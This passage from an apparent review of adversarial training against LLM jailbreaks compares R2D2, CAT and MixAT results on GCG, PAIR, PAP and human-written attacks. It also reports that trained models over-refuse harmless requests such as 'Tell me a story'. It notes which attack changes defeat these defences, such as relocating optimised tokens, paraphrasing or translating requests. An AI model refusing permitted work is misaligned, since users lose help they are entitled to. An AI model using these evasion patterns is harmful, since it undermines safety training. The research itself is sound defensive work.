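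The 5.5% success rate for GCG makes the model look more robust than it is, because plain requests succeeded 14.2% of the time. On average, the optimised tokens made this model more likely to refuse, so an attacker would simply leave them out. When requests came with background material, plain requests succeeded 48% of the time and GCG succeeded 21% of the time.

Zephyr is also a weak baseline for R2D2. It answered two thirds of the unaltered requests, so it had hardly learned to refuse, and some of R2D2's improvement may come from teaching refusal rather than from the optimised prompts. A control model trained to refuse unaltered requests would have separated the two effects.

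### Training on perturbed word vectors

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced GCG with ten steps of PGD on the word vectors. Its method, CAT, again pushes the model away from the harmful answer and towards a fixed refusal, with seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. For the three models with 7 billion weights, the attack could move each word vector by 5% to 7.5% of the average vector's length.

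Five models were tested on 40 HarmBench requests. Each table cell gives the figures before and after training. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation out of 10.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% / 5% | 12.5% / 5% | 27.5% / 15% | 5.76 / 4.64 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% / 5% | 12.5% / 2.5% | 40% / 40% | 8.14 / 7.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% / 17.5% | 65% / 0% | 90% / 77.5% | 6.74 / 5.81 |
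| Zephyr 7B | 75% / 5% | 60% / 0% | 87.5% / 10% | 7.28 / 5.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% / 5% | 10% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6.27 / 6.04 |

Training on inputs that correspond to no text protected all five models against GCG. Protection against PAIR, whose prompts are readable, ranged from large to none. The test used only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and a measured attack success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

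Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini without the perturbations, a control that R2D2 lacked. They used CAPO, a variant of the method that needs no ordinary examples. GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, down for Gemma and up for Phi-3-Mini, so for these two models at least, the gain came from the perturbations.

They also report that resistance to vector attacks predicts resistance to GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the p-value they give (0.0075) is what this correlation would produce with only four data points.

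The models resisted the attack only when the researchers limited the size of the perturbation. Without that limit, the attack broke every model. This matters a great deal if a company publishes its model's weights, but little if it keeps them private.

Xhonneux and colleagues say their training needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2, but they assume that R2D2 takes 2,000 steps. Mazeika and colleagues report 500, and correcting this alone lowers the factor to about 75. *MixAT* (2025) estimates an even smaller gap in money, at $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT on a model of the same size.

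### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so these figures mean little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests. Mazeika and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 6.0 for R2D2, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model, and concluded that training preserved general performance.

Xhonneux and colleagues then gave R2D2 40 harmless requests worded like the ones in HarmBench. It answered 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story", for instance, but answered the same request in a politer form. It had apparently learned to refuse commands, because most of the harmful requests in its training data were phrased that way. CAT models mostly answered, though Phi-3-Mini's answer rate fell from 97.5% to 65%.

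Researchers usually miss this problem because they run multiple-choice tests such as MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a chatbot's conversations. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr after CAT refused 217, while Zephyr without adversarial training refused none.

XSTest is a harder check, with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. According to *MixAT*, Zephyr answered 98.8% of them before adversarial training, 50.8% after CAT and 33.6% after R2D2.

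### Mixing readable and unreadable inputs

*MixAT* tests whether readable training prompts add robustness. In half of the training batches, its method rewrites each harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase and then perturbs the paraphrase's word vectors, while in the rest it perturbs those of the plain request. A second version replaces 10% of the inputs with prompts optimised by GCG.

The evaluation again used 40 HarmBench requests. It also counts how many of them at least one of the attacks (or a plain request) got the model to answer. This is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve than any single column. These are the results for Zephyr 7B:

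| Trained on | PAP | PAIR | Human-written | GCG | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG prompts (R2D2) | 65% | 7.5% | 45% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Perturbed vectors (CAT) | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15% | 57.5% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
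| MixAT with GCG prompts | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

(The text gives 12.5% instead of 15% for MixAT's worst case.)

Methods that trained on only one kind of input left at least 70% of the requests open to at least one attack, even if they did well against others. Combining the inputs worked far better, including on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, the worst-case rate was 82.5% with CAT alone, 100% with paraphrases alone and 7.5% with both.

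Adding GCG prompts to training lowered the worst-case number of successful attacks on all three models where the researchers tried it, from a total of 22 in 120 to 11. The three models faced the same 40 requests, so this is weaker evidence than 120 independent trials would be. Training with the added prompts also took about eight times as much compute.

MixAT reduces usefulness more than the Zephyr results indicate. After MixAT, the other three models in the main comparison answered only 40% to 47% of XSTest prompts, down from 98% or more. Qwen2.5-14B's MT-Bench score fell from 8.5 to 6.2.

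Some of the figures also conflict with earlier ones. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 7.5% of the time here, compared with 48% in HarmBench and 60% in the results table of Xhonneux and colleagues (their text gives 40%). Against Zephyr trained with CAT, it succeeded 42.5% of the time here, compared with 10% in the original CAT paper. Differences in the chat template or in how PAIR was set up may explain these discrepancies. PAIR's success rate against a model varies between evaluations, so a single figure should not be treated as a stable property of the model.

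MixAT also tested training on a fixed set of adversarial inputs, all generated in advance against the original model. Compared with generating inputs against the current model during training, this about doubled the worst-case attack success rate, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

### Attackers who adapt, and larger models

GCG, PAIR and TAP all search for prompts that work against the model under test, so the rates above reflect some adaptation. Xhonneux and colleagues also ran a stronger attack designed to be adjusted to each model. Training Phi-3-Mini with either of their methods cut this attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. But they used the attack's published settings, and an attacker who knew about the training might choose different ones.

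Attackers can also submit the same prompt repeatedly. The MixAT paper sampled ten answers per prompt and found that a higher temperature (more randomness in the model's choice of words) barely changed the average success rate but made it more likely that at least one of the ten was harmful.

Howe and colleagues provide the best evidence on model size. They mostly studied classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, which let them compare models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples with GCG, which appended ten tokens to each, and added the results to a pool of training data. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

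Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more computation to reach the same robustness. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion weights.

Howe and colleagues then tested the GCG-trained models against other attacks. Models of every size also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that appends tokens in the same place. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model reliably resisted. All of these attacks used optimised strings of tokens, so moving the strings was enough to remove much of the robustness gained from training.

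Length seems to matter less than position. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues from theory that the length of the optimised text used in training need only grow with the square root of the length of the attacker's text, and supports this with tests on five chat models.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders use. For a model of any given size, if the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker can restore a 2% success rate with less than twice as much computation as before. The curves shift in the defender's favour as models grow, which suggests that defence might eventually take less computation than attack. However, this extrapolates from classifiers, and their results for new kinds of attack are worse for the defender.

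### Readable attacks and unreadable training inputs

If naturalness decided which inputs are worth training on, perturbed word vectors should be useless against readable jailbreaks. On Zephyr, they cut the success of human-written jailbreaks from 100% to 5%, while training on readable paraphrases cut it only to 57.5%. On Qwen2.5-32B the contrast was starker, at 0% and 100%. (Training on paraphrases hardly worked at all on that model, which may just have been a bad run.)

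Robustness seems to depend more on whether the attack keeps the request's original wording. GCG appends tokens to a request and human-written jailbreaks typically wrap it in a template, so both leave the request intact, whereas PAP, PAIR and TAP reword it. When the four models in *MixAT* were trained with CAT, GCG, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks succeeded at most 12.5% of the time on each model, but PAP, PAIR and TAP succeeded between 27.5% and 72.5% of the time. The reason may be that training on small perturbations teaches a model to recognise slightly distorted requests, while a paraphrase changes the request far more than the perturbation budget allows.

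Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of what people might write. To broaden that coverage, they generate varied, plausible prompts with a text diffusion model, then perturb the prompts' word vectors. They report much higher robustness than earlier methods. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, also use perturbations but give more weight to the examples that are hardest for the model.

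Over-refusal can make a model seem more robust than it is. A model that refuses half of the harmless requests in XSTest will also refuse many jailbreaks, whether or not it has learned to recognise them. Training on readable prompts does not prevent over-refusal. *CHASE* (2026) describes training a model against prompts rewritten by an attacker that learns by trial and error. This model resisted a wider range of attacks than one trained on fixed templates, but it also refused harmless requests framed as fiction, games or roleplay, which are common disguises in real jailbreaks.

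A fair comparison would hold the refusal rate on harmless requests fixed. The MixAT paper came close to this by scaling the trained change to the model's weights up and down. As the scale rose, the attack success rate fell faster with MixAT than with CAT, and MixAT's usefulness was similar or better at every setting, so its advantage on Zephyr doesn't come only from refusing more.

Some defences may also not need adversarial inputs. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that selects and rescales parts of a model's attention mechanism instead of using adversarial training. It rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, 97.2% when trained only on GCG prompts, and 98.3% when trained only on human-written jailbreaks. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 10% and 12% on its over-refusal test. The naturalness of the training prompts made almost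 no difference for this method, though an average can hide an individual attack that usually succeeds.
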